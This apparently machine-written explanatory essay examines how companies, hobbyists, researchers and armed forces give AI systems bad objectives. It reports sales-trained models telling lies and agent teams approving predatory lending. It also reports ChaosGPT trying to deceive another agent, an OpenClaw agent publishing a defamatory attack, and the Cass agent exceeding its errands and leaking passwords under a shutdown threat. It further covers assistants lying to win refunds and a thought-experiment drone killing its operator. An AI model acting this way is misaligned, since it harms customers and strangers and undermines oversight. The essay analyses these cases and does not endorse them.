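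So training for sales doesn't always teach a model to lie. It does when lies are persuasive and go unpunished. Lies couldn't be punished in this experiment, because the simulated customers saw only the pitches and couldn't check them. Real customers could, as El and Zou point out, and they can also return products. But people were not much harder to persuade than the simulated customers. When El and Zou showed 925 pairs of product descriptions to human participants, the participants preferred the trained Llama's version 56.2% of the time, compared with 55.9% in simulation.

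The rates are also low enough for a business to miss. A shop that read 100 of the trained Llama's pitches would expect two or three to contain a false claim, about the same as before training. If it sent out a million pitches, the increase from 2.28% to 2.60% would mean about 3,200 more with false claims.

The developer can sometimes stop this. When El and Zou tried to train an OpenAI model on election material through OpenAI's own service, the system rejected the job. They met no similar restriction on training a model to sell things.

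### Teams of agents

Businesses increasingly give a job to several agents, with one managing and others doing research, costing or coding. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, compared single agents with teams on 12 tasks. It found that teams could be less aligned, even though each agent had had the developer's safety training and might have been expected to catch the others' mistakes.

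Ten of the tasks were consulting jobs based on cases in which US regulators had penalised real companies. In one, a bank wants to raise its lending profits by 25%. According to the bank's data, its most profitable customers include poorer households and some minority communities, who often extend their loans and pay late fees. A single agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 refused to help target these people and suggested fairer products. Model graders gave its proposal 2 out of 7 for business value and 7 out of 7 for ethics. A team of agents running on the same model proposed focusing on areas with household incomes below $45,000, and added a plan for documenting the bank's reasons in case regulators asked. The team's proposal scored 5.5 for business value and 2.5 for ethics.

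Across the consulting tasks, teams scored about 0.55 higher than single agents on business and 0.48 lower on ethics, on scales from 0 to 1. Single agents refused more often, which accounts for about a fifth of the difference in ethics. Human raters, who didn't know whether a team or a single agent had written each proposal, also found the teams' proposals less ethical.

Shen and colleagues read the agents' messages to see what had gone wrong. One agent, asked only for financial projections, produced them without considering who would pay the fees. Some agents objected, but the others ignored their emails and then stopped writing to them, so the agents who were still cooperating produced the final report. In a software task, one agent designed a fairly balanced news recommendation system, then approved another agent's plan that maximised misinformation.

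The bank's objective may not have been poorly specified. Its executives had asked for a strategy they could defend against accusations of predatory lending, and they got one. If that was what they wanted, the harm is closer to misuse. The software tasks are clearer examples of poor specification. In one, agents had to build a system to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, while keeping down both costs and missed cases. Treating a patient cost eight times as much as discharging one. Single agents tended to treat nearly everybody, while the teams found most of the cheapest policies, which also missed the most cases, a result no hospital manager asking for savings would want.

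The ethics gap between teams and single agents depends on the model and the task. With the newer Opus 4.5, it almost vanished in the consulting and sepsis tasks but was as large as before in the news task. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 showed little gap, but only because its single agents also scored badly on ethics. A business can't use tests of the model alone to predict which of these results it will get from a team, and most businesses will not run tests of their own.

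### Whether the company is the maximiser

None of the regulators' cases behind these tasks involved AI agents. Countrywide, a mortgage lender, paid $335 million to settle allegations that it had charged minority borrowers more. Wells Fargo paid $3 billion after its staff, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened millions of accounts that customers hadn't authorised. This raises an older argument that companies are already poorly specified maximisers.

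The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang argued in *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, a December 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, that technology start-ups already behave like Elon Musk's example of an AI that picks strawberries and ends up covering the world in strawberry fields. Chiang wrote that start-ups pursue growth without the insight to ask whether they should, and that their executives fear a ruthless AI because they imagine it behaving like their own firms. Charles Stross, another science-fiction writer, described companies as old, slow AIs in a talk the same month. Whatever a company says it is for, it needs revenue to survive, so it pursues revenue.

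Scott Alexander, who wrote the blog Slate Star Codex, answered Chiang in a 2018 post titled *Maybe the Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers*. He argued that companies' resemblance to a dangerous AI is no evidence that such an AI is impossible, and that the origin of a fear doesn't settle whether it is justified. In an earlier post, he had argued that organisations aren't superintelligent in the sense that matters, since no number of eight-year-olds working as a team could beat a chess grandmaster. A company can do more work than a person, but its plans can only be about as clever as the best ones its cleverest people can think of.

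Alexander seems right about this, but his reply doesn't refute most of Chiang's description of companies. If companies do try to maximise a number that leaves out much of what people care about, they are more likely to tell a machine to maximise the same number. Facebook's engagement formulas came about in much this way.

What has kept companies tolerable is that they are bad at maximising. Three brakes matter here, and an agent may lack some of them.

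The law is the most obvious constraint that an instruction to maximise profit leaves out. Price-fixing is a crime in the United States, and executives go to prison for it. An AI agent can't go to prison, and the risk to its owner affects what it does only if somebody includes that risk in the instruction or the developer has trained the model to respect it. An objective that covers only the current financial year also leaves out most fines, because regulators take years to impose them. Wells Fargo's 2020 settlement over unauthorised accounts came long after many of them had earned staff bonuses.

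Companies run by people are also slow to form cartels, which require meetings and trust, and every member is a potential witness. Fable 5 could propose a cartel by email during ordinary business, and it sent about six times as many messages to other agents as Opus 4.8 did. Written proposals are strong evidence, so a cartel of agents might be easier to prosecute than a human one if someone reviews the emails.

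Finally, employees want different things. Some care about their reputation or dislike cheating people, and a few go to the press. Agents that all run on one model may lack this variety. If one copy favours Sol's plan, the copy that runs the shop across the road probably will too.

But an agent can also refuse work that a company's staff would do. The single Opus 4.1 agent turned down a job that resembles what Countrywide's staff allegedly did for years. If developers can make that refusal reliable, including in teams, some businesses would behave better with agents than they did with people. However, a business can choose which agent to use. *AutoVend* (2026) lists a family of newer benchmarks for shops and online stores that judge agents mainly by the money they make. An owner who chose from such a ranking would pick Opus 5 over Opus 4.8, and would have no reason to know about the refunds.

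### How much harm an ordinary business could do

Ordinary businesses are very likely to set bad objectives. They already judge their staff by a number they want to raise, and they can write an instruction to raise it in a minute. There are also far more businesses than laboratories. Even a business that isn't especially reckless could make this mistake by leaving obvious things unsaid, a habit that works well enough with human employees.

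For now, the harm is mostly ordinary business dishonesty. An agent running a vending machine can cheat customers out of a few dollars. A bank's agents could hurt many more people, but the bank would first have to approve the plan and carry it out. Agents are also still fairly easy to fool outside a simulation. Futurism describes one that ran a real vending machine in a newsroom and lost its money. The person who rents an agent can usually switch it off if it does something outrageous.

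Supervision helps too, at least while a business is small. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) explains that the company could check by hand nearly every conversation its real machines had with customers. It couldn't read all the agents' reasoning and their messages to one another, so it set other AI agents to watch them. One simulated year produces 60 to 100 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), which would take a person more than 3,000 hours to read at an ordinary speed.

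Most owners will look at the accounts instead. This works well for catching an agent that gives away stock or wires money to a fraudulent wholesaler, but poorly for catching a cartel, because a cartel appears in the accounts as higher profits. An owner who sees profits rise is more likely to give the agent a second machine to run than to read its emails.

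## Individuals and small groups, careless or malicious

A business that gives its agent a bad goal usually means no harm. In *Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (2015), the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues that people who do mean harm are the bigger problem, and that most AI safety research has focused on poor design instead.

### Builders who want to cause harm

Yampolskiy classifies dangerous AI systems by whether they became dangerous before or after release, and by whether the cause was a deliberate act, a mistake, the system's surroundings, or changes the system made to itself. OpenAI's boat-racing program would count as a mistake before release, and a careless instruction to a rented agent as a mistake after release. Yampolskiy includes the user who gives "a poorly thought-through command" in the latter category.

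He considers deliberate design the most dangerous cause because a malicious designer can include every fault that might otherwise arise by accident. If somebody adds a fault on purpose, sceptics can't reply, as they often do to warnings about AI, that the predicted fault may never appear in a finished system.

This is a reasonable argument about the worst case, but it doesn't show that malicious builders are common or that they could build anything powerful. The organisations with the most computing power are mostly trying to sell products.

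Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016), in *Unethical Research*, list eleven sorts of people and organisations that might create a malevolent AI. They stress how numerous such builders could be, but don't estimate how many there are. A malicious goal can also be perfectly well specified from its author's side, so the list needs some sorting:

- Doomsday cults, and people who want an AI to kill them, would get what they asked for if the AI killed everybody.
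- Armed forces, governments, corporations, criminals, hackers, would-be rulers of the world and psychopaths in search of fame all need the world to carry on. (Even a psychopath who wants a place in the history books needs somebody to read them.) If an AI built for one of them destroyed everything, its goal would be as badly specified as the paperclip maximiser's.
- People who deny that AI is risky, and ignore caution to prove it, don't want any harm at all. Unethical safety researchers who build a faulty system to justify their funding presumably want a scare and not a disaster.

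The deniers are the best fit for a poorly specified maximiser, since they have the least reason to check what they have built.

Pistono and Yampolskiy also describe designers who are ill-informed but not malicious. They connect an untested system to the internet, let it see personal information and give it goals without thinking through the side effects. The description was written in 2016 as a warning to future development teams, and it now fits how some people set up AI agents at home.

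### Pinker's reply, and what cheap models do to it

The psychologist Steven Pinker argues in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas* that without human cooperation even a power-hungry AI would remain "an impotent brain in a vat". Popular Science's *We’re told to fear robots*, which Pinker adapted from his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, borrows an example from the computer scientist Ramez Naam. An AI might design a faster chip for itself in an instant, but making it would still take people, a factory, a great deal of energy and materials from all over the world. Pinker also mocks the fear that teenagers will take down the internet from their bedrooms.

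On this reasoning, a lone evil genius is an unlikely builder, because one person would need the wish to do enormous harm, the talent to create a powerful AI, and a team of helpers who kept quiet about it. Some made-up figures illustrate this. Suppose that one in 100,000 of 5 billion adults has the wish. That leaves 50,000 people. If one in 10,000 of them has the talent, five are left. If one in 100 of those can find the helpers, the expected number of evil geniuses is 0.05.

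Cheap access to strong models removes some of these requirements. A person who can rent or download a capable model doesn't need the talent to create one, so the expected number rises from 0.05 to 500. If AI agents can also do the helpers' work, it goes back up to 50,000. But the model these people had would not be a superintelligence, and millions of others could also get it, including the people trying to stop them.

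A laboratory can now build an AI model that a stranger then puts to work. The laboratory may test its model thoroughly and still not know what goal, accounts or passwords the stranger will give it. Pinker also calls the paperclip story "self-refuting", partly because it requires people clever enough to design an all-powerful AI but foolish enough to give it control of the universe without testing it. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* quotes his view that no technologically sophisticated society would ever "invent and empower" a machine that pursued one goal and ignored all others. His objection is a good one if the same team designs the AI and gives it control.

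The point about cooperation holds up best. An agent still needs websites, companies and people to cooperate with it, and so far they often haven't.

### ChaosGPT

In April 2023, somebody gave an AI agent called ChaosGPT the goals of destroying humanity, achieving global dominance and attaining immortality, and set it to keep running until it had finished. VICE's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) reports that the agent ran on Auto-GPT, free software that let a language model split a goal into smaller tasks, search the web and save notes for itself.

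ChaosGPT searched for the most destructive weapons, found a news article about a Soviet nuclear bomb, and decided to tweet about it to attract followers. It recruited a second AI agent to do more research, but that agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT tried to deceive it, failed, and resumed searching alone. When VICE reported on ChaosGPT, its only effect on the world had been two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

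ChaosGPT could do little except search and tweet, so nobody needed to intervene. The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI* reports that ChaosGPT used GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's official service, so OpenAI could have cut it off.

The user who ran ChaosGPT was probably trying to make an entertaining video, not acting out of malice. The goal was badly specified, because achieving it would have killed the user along with everyone else, and the user was relying on the agent being too weak to succeed. That was safe to assume with GPT-3.5 but is less safe with newer models, as OpenAI found in July 2026 when models it was testing broke into another company's systems.

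### The agent that attacked a volunteer

OpenClaw, released in November 2025, was much better than earlier software for running agents at home. Krebs on Security (2026) describes it as an open-source agent that runs on a person's own computer and acts on its own initiative. The owner describes the agent's character in a file called SOUL.md, which the agent can also edit.

In February 2026 an OpenClaw agent called MJ Rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib, free software for drawing graphs that has about 130 million downloads a month. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it. The project had been receiving a lot of poor AI-written code, so it required each contribution to involve a human who understood it. According to Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the agent then searched the internet for information about him and published an attack of about 1,100 words.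 The agent accused him of prejudice and of guarding a "little fiefdom", guessed at his insecurities, and presented invented details as facts.

The agent's operator later came forward anonymously. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* reports that the operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to open-source software. The AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026) reproduces a later post by Shambaugh that includes the operator's statement and the SOUL.md file.

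The goal was harmless: "Find bugs in science-related open source projects. Fix them. Open PRs." (PRs, or pull requests, are proposed changes to a project's code.) The file described the agent as a "scientific programming God" and encouraged it to have strong opinions, champion free speech and not stand down when it was right. The only real rule, according to the file, was not to be an asshole or leak private information, and "Everything else is fair game."

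The instructions didn't ask for an attack on anyone, and they included a limit on the agent's behaviour, but it failed. Shambaugh was struck by how ordinary the instructions were, with none of the elaborate tricks people use to get round a model's safety training.

The operator hardly watched the agent. They had told it to schedule its own work and blog about it, so that they could read the blog instead of receiving messages. When it reported a comment on its code, they usually answered "you respond, dont ask me". By their own account, they sent "five to ten word replies with min supervision" and didn't read the attack before it went online. After the agent told them about the angry response, they advised it to "act more professional" and left it running.

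The agent ran for six days after the attack. Its activity on GitHub, where it had been submitting code, stopped after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut it down.

The operator ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, which protected the operator's personal data but did not protect Shambaugh. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no company could see everything the agent was doing. A laboratory or a large business risks its reputation if its system attacks a stranger, but an anonymous operator doesn't, and so has less reason to check what the agent is doing.

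We can't be sure that the agent acted alone. In a follow-up post, Shambaugh used GitHub's records to show that the agent published the attack eight hours into a 59-hour stretch of activity that continued day and night. A person wouldn't work like that, but could have sent the agent a message at any point. Shambaugh later estimated a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without its operator's direction or approval, a 20% chance that the operator directed or approved it, and a 5% chance that a human was pretending to be an AI.

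Even if the agent did act alone, it is unclear who chose the combative parts of its character. Some lines in the file have a human's spelling mistakes, and others read like AI writing. The operator doesn't know when "Don't stand down" was added. If the operator wrote that line, it was a mistake in Yampolskiy's sense, but if the agent wrote it, the agent had changed itself and nobody chose that part of its goal.

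"Maximiser" would be a strong word for this agent. Its task had no end point, and it treated a maintainer as an obstacle, but it also apologised and attacked nobody else.

### Cass and the mugs

The mathematician Hannah Fry and the software engineer Brendan Maginnis ran a more closely watched experiment. Human Resources Director's *An AI agent tried to sell mugs to save itself* (2026) reports that they used OpenClaw to build an agent called Cass and gave it about two weeks, with access to email, social media accounts and a payment card.

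They began with small errands, and Cass overdid some of them. When asked to report a pothole in London, it sent a complaint to an address it had found, then also wrote to Fry's member of Parliament and signed the letter with Fry's name. When asked to buy 50 paperclips, it found a bargain but couldn't get past the shop's bot checks, and it ran up more than $100 in AI usage costs in the attempt.

Cass then designed a mug with a programmer's joke on it and opened an online shop, without anyone showing it how. Fry's team told it they would switch it off and erase its memory unless it made a sale by 9 a.m. Cass sent a stream of messages and posts. It offered the mug to the Science Museum and emailed a newspaper's technology editor to say it was an AI with a few hours left, but it sold nothing.

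Fry's team prompted any concern Cass had for its own survival by choosing its goal and attaching the threat. Telling a journalist about the threat was also quite a good way to sell a mug, and a model playing a desperate shopkeeper might have written the same email. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for a drive to stay alive, but it shows how an agent behaves when a person adds pressure to a target.

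One sale would have met the target, but the team had set no limit on whom Cass could contact or what it could tell them. The damage was limited because customers didn't buy anything.

Pressure wasn't even necessary for the worst result. The team told Cass not to share anything sensitive with an engineer called George, who was really Fry using another phone number. Fry talked it into disclosing its passwords, which it then posted on a public website. An agent like this can end up serving a goal that its owner never gave it, because somebody else supplied one. For Yampolskiy that would be a deliberate cause, but it depended on a careless owner having handed over the passwords in the first place. (Here the owner was careless on purpose.)

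Both agents had unusual owners, one running a social experiment and the other making a video. A more ordinary request can have similar results. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents go rogue chasing a £350 train refund*, reports that Vals AI, a company that evaluates models, asked six personal assistants to get a refund after the 28-day deadline for claims had passed. One assistant spammed a parliamentary office 50 times and another lied to a bank. One also told five companies about an illness in the family to pressure them. Most people who ask for a refund want it only if they can get it decently, but wouldn't think to say so. The honest course was to give up, as it was with the impossible tasks in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests.

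Expertise helps less than one would hope. Fortune (2026) describes how Yue, a director in Meta's superintelligence group, tried an OpenClaw assistant on a small practice inbox with an instruction to check with her first. She then gave it her whole inbox, and the instruction stopped working because there were so many emails. She called this a "rookie mistake". She had tested the system, which is more than many owners do, but her test was too small to reveal the fault.

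### Many operators, limited agents

Many people can now make these mistakes. Soon after OpenClaw became popular, an entrepreneur launched Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and *Agents Unleashed* reports that users had directed over a million agents to open accounts by the end of the week. There were fewer owners than agents, because one person can run many. Shambaugh also mentions an early Tsinghua University study that estimated 54% of the activity on Moltbook came from humans posing as bots.

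A scan by the security company Bitdefender found more than 135,000 copies of OpenClaw exposed on the internet, many with their default settings, according to Mishcon de Reya's *OpenClaw and the hidden dangers of agentic AI*. This measures carelessness about security, not about goals, but an owner who has never changed the settings probably hasn't spent long on the wording of the goal.

The opening comparison of ten laboratories with 100,000 hobbyists therefore used a modest figure for the hobbyists. With a million agents and the same invented fault rate of 1%, 10,000 agents would be faulty. The hobbyists would then be as likely as the laboratories to produce a dangerous agent if only about one faulty agent in 40,000 were dangerous, instead of one in 4,000.

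The real share could easily be below that for now. MJ Rathbun upset one person and wasted the time of several others. Cass leaked its own passwords. Neither controlled anything that many people depend on, and most private owners have no such control to give an AI. They also can't train a frontier model, so they have to rent one from a developer or use one that a developer has published. If they rent, the developer can refuse certain requests, watch for trouble and close the account.

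Open-weight models weaken this protection. The strongest are some months behind the frontier, and once somebody has downloaded one, its developer can't monitor it or take it back. Shambaugh notes that OpenClaw itself was already on hundreds of thousands of personal computers when he wrote, and that no company could switch it off. The largest open-weight models need expensive hardware, which most individuals would have to rent, so somebody else might notice what they were doing. But an individual can run a good smaller model at home.

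Individuals lag the laboratories by some months, so they are unlikely to be the first to run a system of any given ability. By then the laboratories will have run thousands of copies and may have discovered its worst behaviours. The delay helps only if the laboratories publish what they find and the people who maintain websites, banks and power grids use the time to prepare. After that, the same ability is available to careless owners who have never read a safety report, and to every malicious builder on Pistono and Yampolskiy's list.

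Malicious owners will probably do more damage per person than careless ones, because they intend harm. But much of that damage will come from misuse rather than badly specified goals, so careless owners are more relevant here, and there are almost certainly far more of them. None of the people who set up these agents seems to have wanted the harm that followed, except whoever may have directed the attack on Shambaugh.

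Pistono and Yampolskiy worried that open-source AI would let people with little skill turn a safe product into a harmful one, but noted that more people have historically worked on fixing software than on doing damage with it. That is some comfort when the fault is in shared code, because one volunteer can repair it for everybody. A bad goal in a private SOUL.md is harder for other people to fix because usually only the owner can see it, and MJ Rathbun's owner was reading the blog.

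## Universities, small firms and armed forces: what surveys of AI projects show

Most of the builders described so far attracted attention because something went wrong. Two surveys of advanced AI, from 2020 and 2026, instead start with a list of builders and record what precautions each one takes, so they can include builders whose systems have caused no known trouble.

### The 72 projects of 2020

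*2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) identified 72 projects working on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can reason across a wide range of subjects. The survey, conducted for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a research organisation, was meant to cover every such project in the world.

They searched the web, a database of companies and the code-sharing site GitHub, went through a specialist journal and conference proceedings, and followed up suggestions from readers of a similar survey in 2017. A project counted as active if it had shown any public sign of activity in the past three years. They then classified each project from what it had published. On safety, they used four labels:

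- 18 projects were "active", with dedicated work on making AGI safe.
- 12 were "moderate", which means that they acknowledged the problem but had no dedicated work on it.
- 4 were "dismissive" of the concern.
- 38 had published too little for anyone to tell.

So only a quarter of the projects were visibly working on safety, although others may have been doing so in private.

About half of the projects (39) were at least partly in private corporations, and 15 were at least partly in universities or other academic institutions. Fitzgerald and colleagues describe three clusters: companies that work on safety and say they want to benefit humanity; academic projects that aim to advance knowledge and do no safety work; and companies, mostly small, that also do no safety work. They suggest that researchers who see AGI as an intellectual achievement are more likely to consider building it worthwhile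 in itself and pay little attention to its dangers.

The contrast between universities and companies is weaker than these clusters suggest. Among projects based only in academic institutions, 5 of 13 (38%) were active or moderate on safety, compared with 19 of 42 (45%) among those based only in companies. If one more academic project had mentioned safety, the difference would have disappeared. The projects' stated goals aren't very reliable either, since only three gave profit as a goal, although 45 were in for-profit companies.

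Nine projects had identifiable military connections, six of them in academic institutions. The definition was broad enough to include a university project with a grant from a military research agency, and most of the connections involved basic research. Fitzgerald and colleagues found no public sign of a military pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes. But they could rule out military connections for only two projects, and their search would not have found a secret programme.

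### How most of these projects became minor

Only three of the nine companies in the 2026 survey, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, had a project on the 2020 list. Some of the other six did not exist yet. Fitzgerald and colleagues had looked carefully for an AGI project at Alibaba, now one of the nine, and found none.

One reason is that the surveys left out projects that worked only on deep learning, the training of large artificial neural networks, unless their stated goal was to build AGI. There was too much deep learning research to survey project by project, and experts disagreed about whether it could lead to AGI. Deep learning has since produced all of the leading models. Two of the four largest projects on the 2020 list were trying to simulate the brain.

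The other reason is that deep learning needs so much computing power. Suppose training a leading model takes 10²⁵ calculations, and one specialised chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations a second. A company with 10,000 chips could finish in about a month, but a small firm with ten would need about 80 years. In 2020, 30 of the 72 projects had about five full-time staff or fewer, and some were one person's hobby. So far no group that size has overtaken the companies with the most chips, although a brilliant idea could perhaps have made up for its lack of money.

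Universities and small firms now usually start with somebody else's model, but they can still give an AI a bad goal. They can download a model and train it further, as El and Zou did, and they have fewer people than an AI laboratory to check for new faults. Researchers also build badly specified systems on purpose to study them. These are among the least worrying, because their builders expect the fault and watch for it.

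### What the 2026 grades measure

The Future of Life Institute's safety index of July 2026, which also recorded the weakened pause pledges, covers far fewer builders in much more detail. The institute collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sorted it under 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and current harms. Seven outside experts graded the companies in the areas they knew about, each deciding how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades within each area and then across the six areas.

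| Company | Score (maximum 4.3) | Grade | Answered the institute's questionnaire | Has published its own safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | Yes | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | Yes | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | Yes | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | Yes | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | No | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | No | No |
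| Mistral | 0.33 | F | No | No |

The four companies that did not answer the questionnaire have the four lowest scores. Answering it is one of the 37 indicators, but that can explain only a little of the gap. Companies that neglect safety may be less willing to answer questions about it, and reviewers have less to give credit for when a company does not answer. The institute acknowledges that it is hard to tell a company with poor practices from one that discloses little.

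The institute is a campaigning organisation and says in its summary of the index that it wants to put "reputational pressure" on companies. The seven reviewers include Stuart Russell, and a more optimistic panel might well have given every company higher grades. But it probably would not have put Mistral above Anthropic, because the gap between them is so large.

None of the indicators directly measures the quality of a company's training objectives. The closest one measures whether the company publishes a detailed account of how its models should behave, which lets outsiders compare a model's behaviour with what its developer wanted. But OpenAI had already published guidelines against sycophancy when it trained a version of GPT-4o that flattered people, so a company can do well on this indicator and still choose a bad reward.

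The index is more informative about whether a company would notice a bad objective. Reviewers found that almost no company had its safety tests reviewed by anyone genuinely independent. They credited OpenAI with the broadest testing, but noted that outside testers had finished only after a period of wide internal use. In July, after the institute had stopped collecting evidence, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during internal tests. The reviewers had therefore identified the right kind of gap, but at a company with one of the highest grades.

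The companies with the lowest grades generally don't have the most capable models. DeepSeek, for example, had no model in the top ten when the institute chose which companies to grade. This reduces the immediate danger from careless developers, but only while their models remain less capable.

### The drone in the thought experiment

The index covers armed forces only as customers, through an indicator of how each company governs military use of its models. The best-known story about a badly specified military AI comes from a 2023 speech.

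Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, told a conference in Britain about a drone trained to destroy surface-to-air missile sites. A human operator sometimes told it not to attack. According to Verdict, Hamilton said the drone "got its points by killing that threat", so it killed the operator who was getting in its way. He said that when its trainers taught it not to kill the operator, it destroyed the communications tower the operator used to send it orders.

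Many people shared this as a report of a real simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) explains that Hamilton then said he "mis-spoke" and had been describing a thought experiment from outside the military. The Air Force also denied running any such simulation. Hamilton still called the result "a plausible outcome" and said no experiment was needed to foresee it.

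The story's reasoning is sound. Suppose there are ten missile sites worth 10 points each and the operator forbids attacks on three of them. A drone that obeys gets 70 points, and one that silences the operator first gets 100. A large penalty for killing the operator removes one way of silencing them, but the drone can still get 100 points by destroying the tower.

A better scheme might give the drone 10 points each time it obeys an order not to attack. The drone would then gain nothing by silencing the operator. But it might start proposing targets that the operator is sure to refuse, such as hospitals, because a refusal would earn as much as a successful attack without using up a missile. So even in a very simple game, rewarding obedience is harder than it looks.

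The story is less convincing as a prediction about real weapons. A drone could learn this trick in a simulation only if the programmers had included the operator and the tower as things it could destroy. It would then have to attack them during training, where anyone watching would see it, as OpenAI's researchers saw the boat going in circles. A fault that appeared only in combat would be much more dangerous.

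### Reasons to expect bad military objectives, and reasons not to

Armed forces often need numbers to judge whether they are winning, but these can be poor proxies. In the Vietnam War, US commanders measured progress partly by counting enemy dead, which encouraged units to exaggerate and count civilians as fighters. An AI that chooses targets could have a similar problem if its owners judge it by how many it finds. It can take weeks to learn whether a strike hit the right people, and longer to learn whether it helped end the war, so it is tempting to reward what an analyst can count the same day.

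Secrecy makes such mistakes harder to find. Outside researchers can't test a classified system, and insiders may know only their own part of it. Even at OpenAI, where the work was not classified, one team saw warning signs before the Hugging Face incident, but this did not prevent it.

Armed forces face enemies who use decoys and disguises to create situations unlike those in training, a problem small firms rarely have. A system that has learned the wrong goal is most likely to reveal it in such situations. Enemies also jam radio links, so an armed force may have good military reasons to build a weapon that keeps working without one. While the link is down, the weapon can't receive an order to stop, which is the force's best means of correcting it.

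Armed forces, however, care more about obedience than most organisations do. A weapon that ignores orders is dangerous to its own side, and officers can face punishment for what their units do. The 2023 version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons calls for realistic testing and for designs that let people exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. Armed forces also have long experience of testing equipment that can kill its users.

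Many military tasks are also bounded. An order to destroy a particular bridge has an end point and usually comes with limits on how to do it. Open-ended work, such as finding targets throughout a war or searching for weaknesses in an enemy's computers, is probably more dangerous.

It's hard to say which set of reasons is stronger, because rules and tests protect people only if commanders apply them under pressure. War gives commanders a strong reason to take shortcuts, and outsiders may not find out for years whether they did.

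### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 made some of these arrangements public. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked the company to remove its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

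Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had helped write up the boat race for OpenAI in 2016. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) argued that the best current models were "simply not reliable enough to power fully autonomous weapons". He did not object to such weapons in principle, since he thought they might prove critical to national defence, and had offered to work with the Pentagon to make the models more reliable.

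At the end of February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. A California court ruled in August that this was illegal retaliation for the company's criticism. In September, an appeals court in Washington upheld another designation, made under a different law. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the appeals court held that weighing the risks of new technology was part of the defence secretary's job. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects it to agree.

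In the dispute, Pentagon officials wanted the right to use Claude for anything lawful, which is different from planning to put it in charge of weapons. The dispute does not show that the Pentagon gave any AI a bad objective. There is a reasonable case for the officials' position. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, argues that the armed forces face operational uncertainty if a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of technology they depend on. For example, a commander would not want to learn during a battle that the supplier disapproved of the mission.

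The dispute shows how a customer can get round a cautious developer. At a meeting in February, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said that many other suppliers had never raised them. If one developer refuses to sell a model for a job because the model is too unreliable, the customer can buy from a less cautious developer whose model may be no more reliable. This resembles the race between developers, except that the buyer creates the pressure.

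The court's order also describes how little a developer may know about how a military uses its model. Anthropic's restrictions existed only in a contract, so it could not enforce them technically, and it could not directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. The military version had a monitor that gave each request a risk score, but Anthropic could not read the scores and the monitor could not block requests. Although Anthropic knows the most about how Claude goes wrong, it might never learn that an officer had given Claude a bad goal.

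The Future of Life Institute reports that Amodei faced questions about Anthropic's possible role in a strike that reportedly killed around 120 children during the US campaign against Iran. He conceded that he did not know how the military had used the system, but said the use did not break the company's rules because a human had made the final decision. Nothing public shows that a faulty objective contributed to those deaths, but if one had, Anthropic would have been poorly placed to find out.

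The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before giving it a top-secret clearance, but that process mainly checks whether a company can protect secrets, not whether its model pursues the right goal. According to the court's list of undisputed facts, models like Claude can act against the goals of the people who trained them, and this risk grows when they work with little supervision.

### Builders that leave no cases

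Much of the detailed evidence about bad objectives comes from companies that published their own mistakes. OpenAI has described the boat race, the reversed sign, the flattering version of GPT-4o and the Hugging Face incident. We know about Facebook's formula mainly because an employee leaked documents. No comparable account has come from DeepSeek or any army, but this is only weak evidence that they have had fewer problems.

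Suppose, with invented numbers, that an open laboratory has 10 serious faults in a year and publishes half of them, while a secretive builder has 20, each with a 1% chance of becoming public. We would read about five of the laboratory's faults, and there would be an 82% chance that we heard about none of the builder's. Counting public cases would therefore make the laboratory look worse, even though the builder had twice as many faults.

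The index has the opposite bias, because companies score higher for disclosing more. OpenAI has a long list of published failures and the second-highest score, and its openness contributes to both. A secretive company tends to look better than it should in a list of incidents and worse than it should in the index. Doing badly in both would be stronger evidence against such a company than either result alone.

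Some faults become public whether or not the builder wants them to. xAI did not answer the questionnaire, but reviewers still knew about reports that its Grok model had made sexual images of real people, including minors, because the public could see the model's output. This was mainly a failure to prevent misuse, not a bad objective. A fault is easiest to hide when its effects stay inside the organisation or when the people it harms can't tell what caused the harm.

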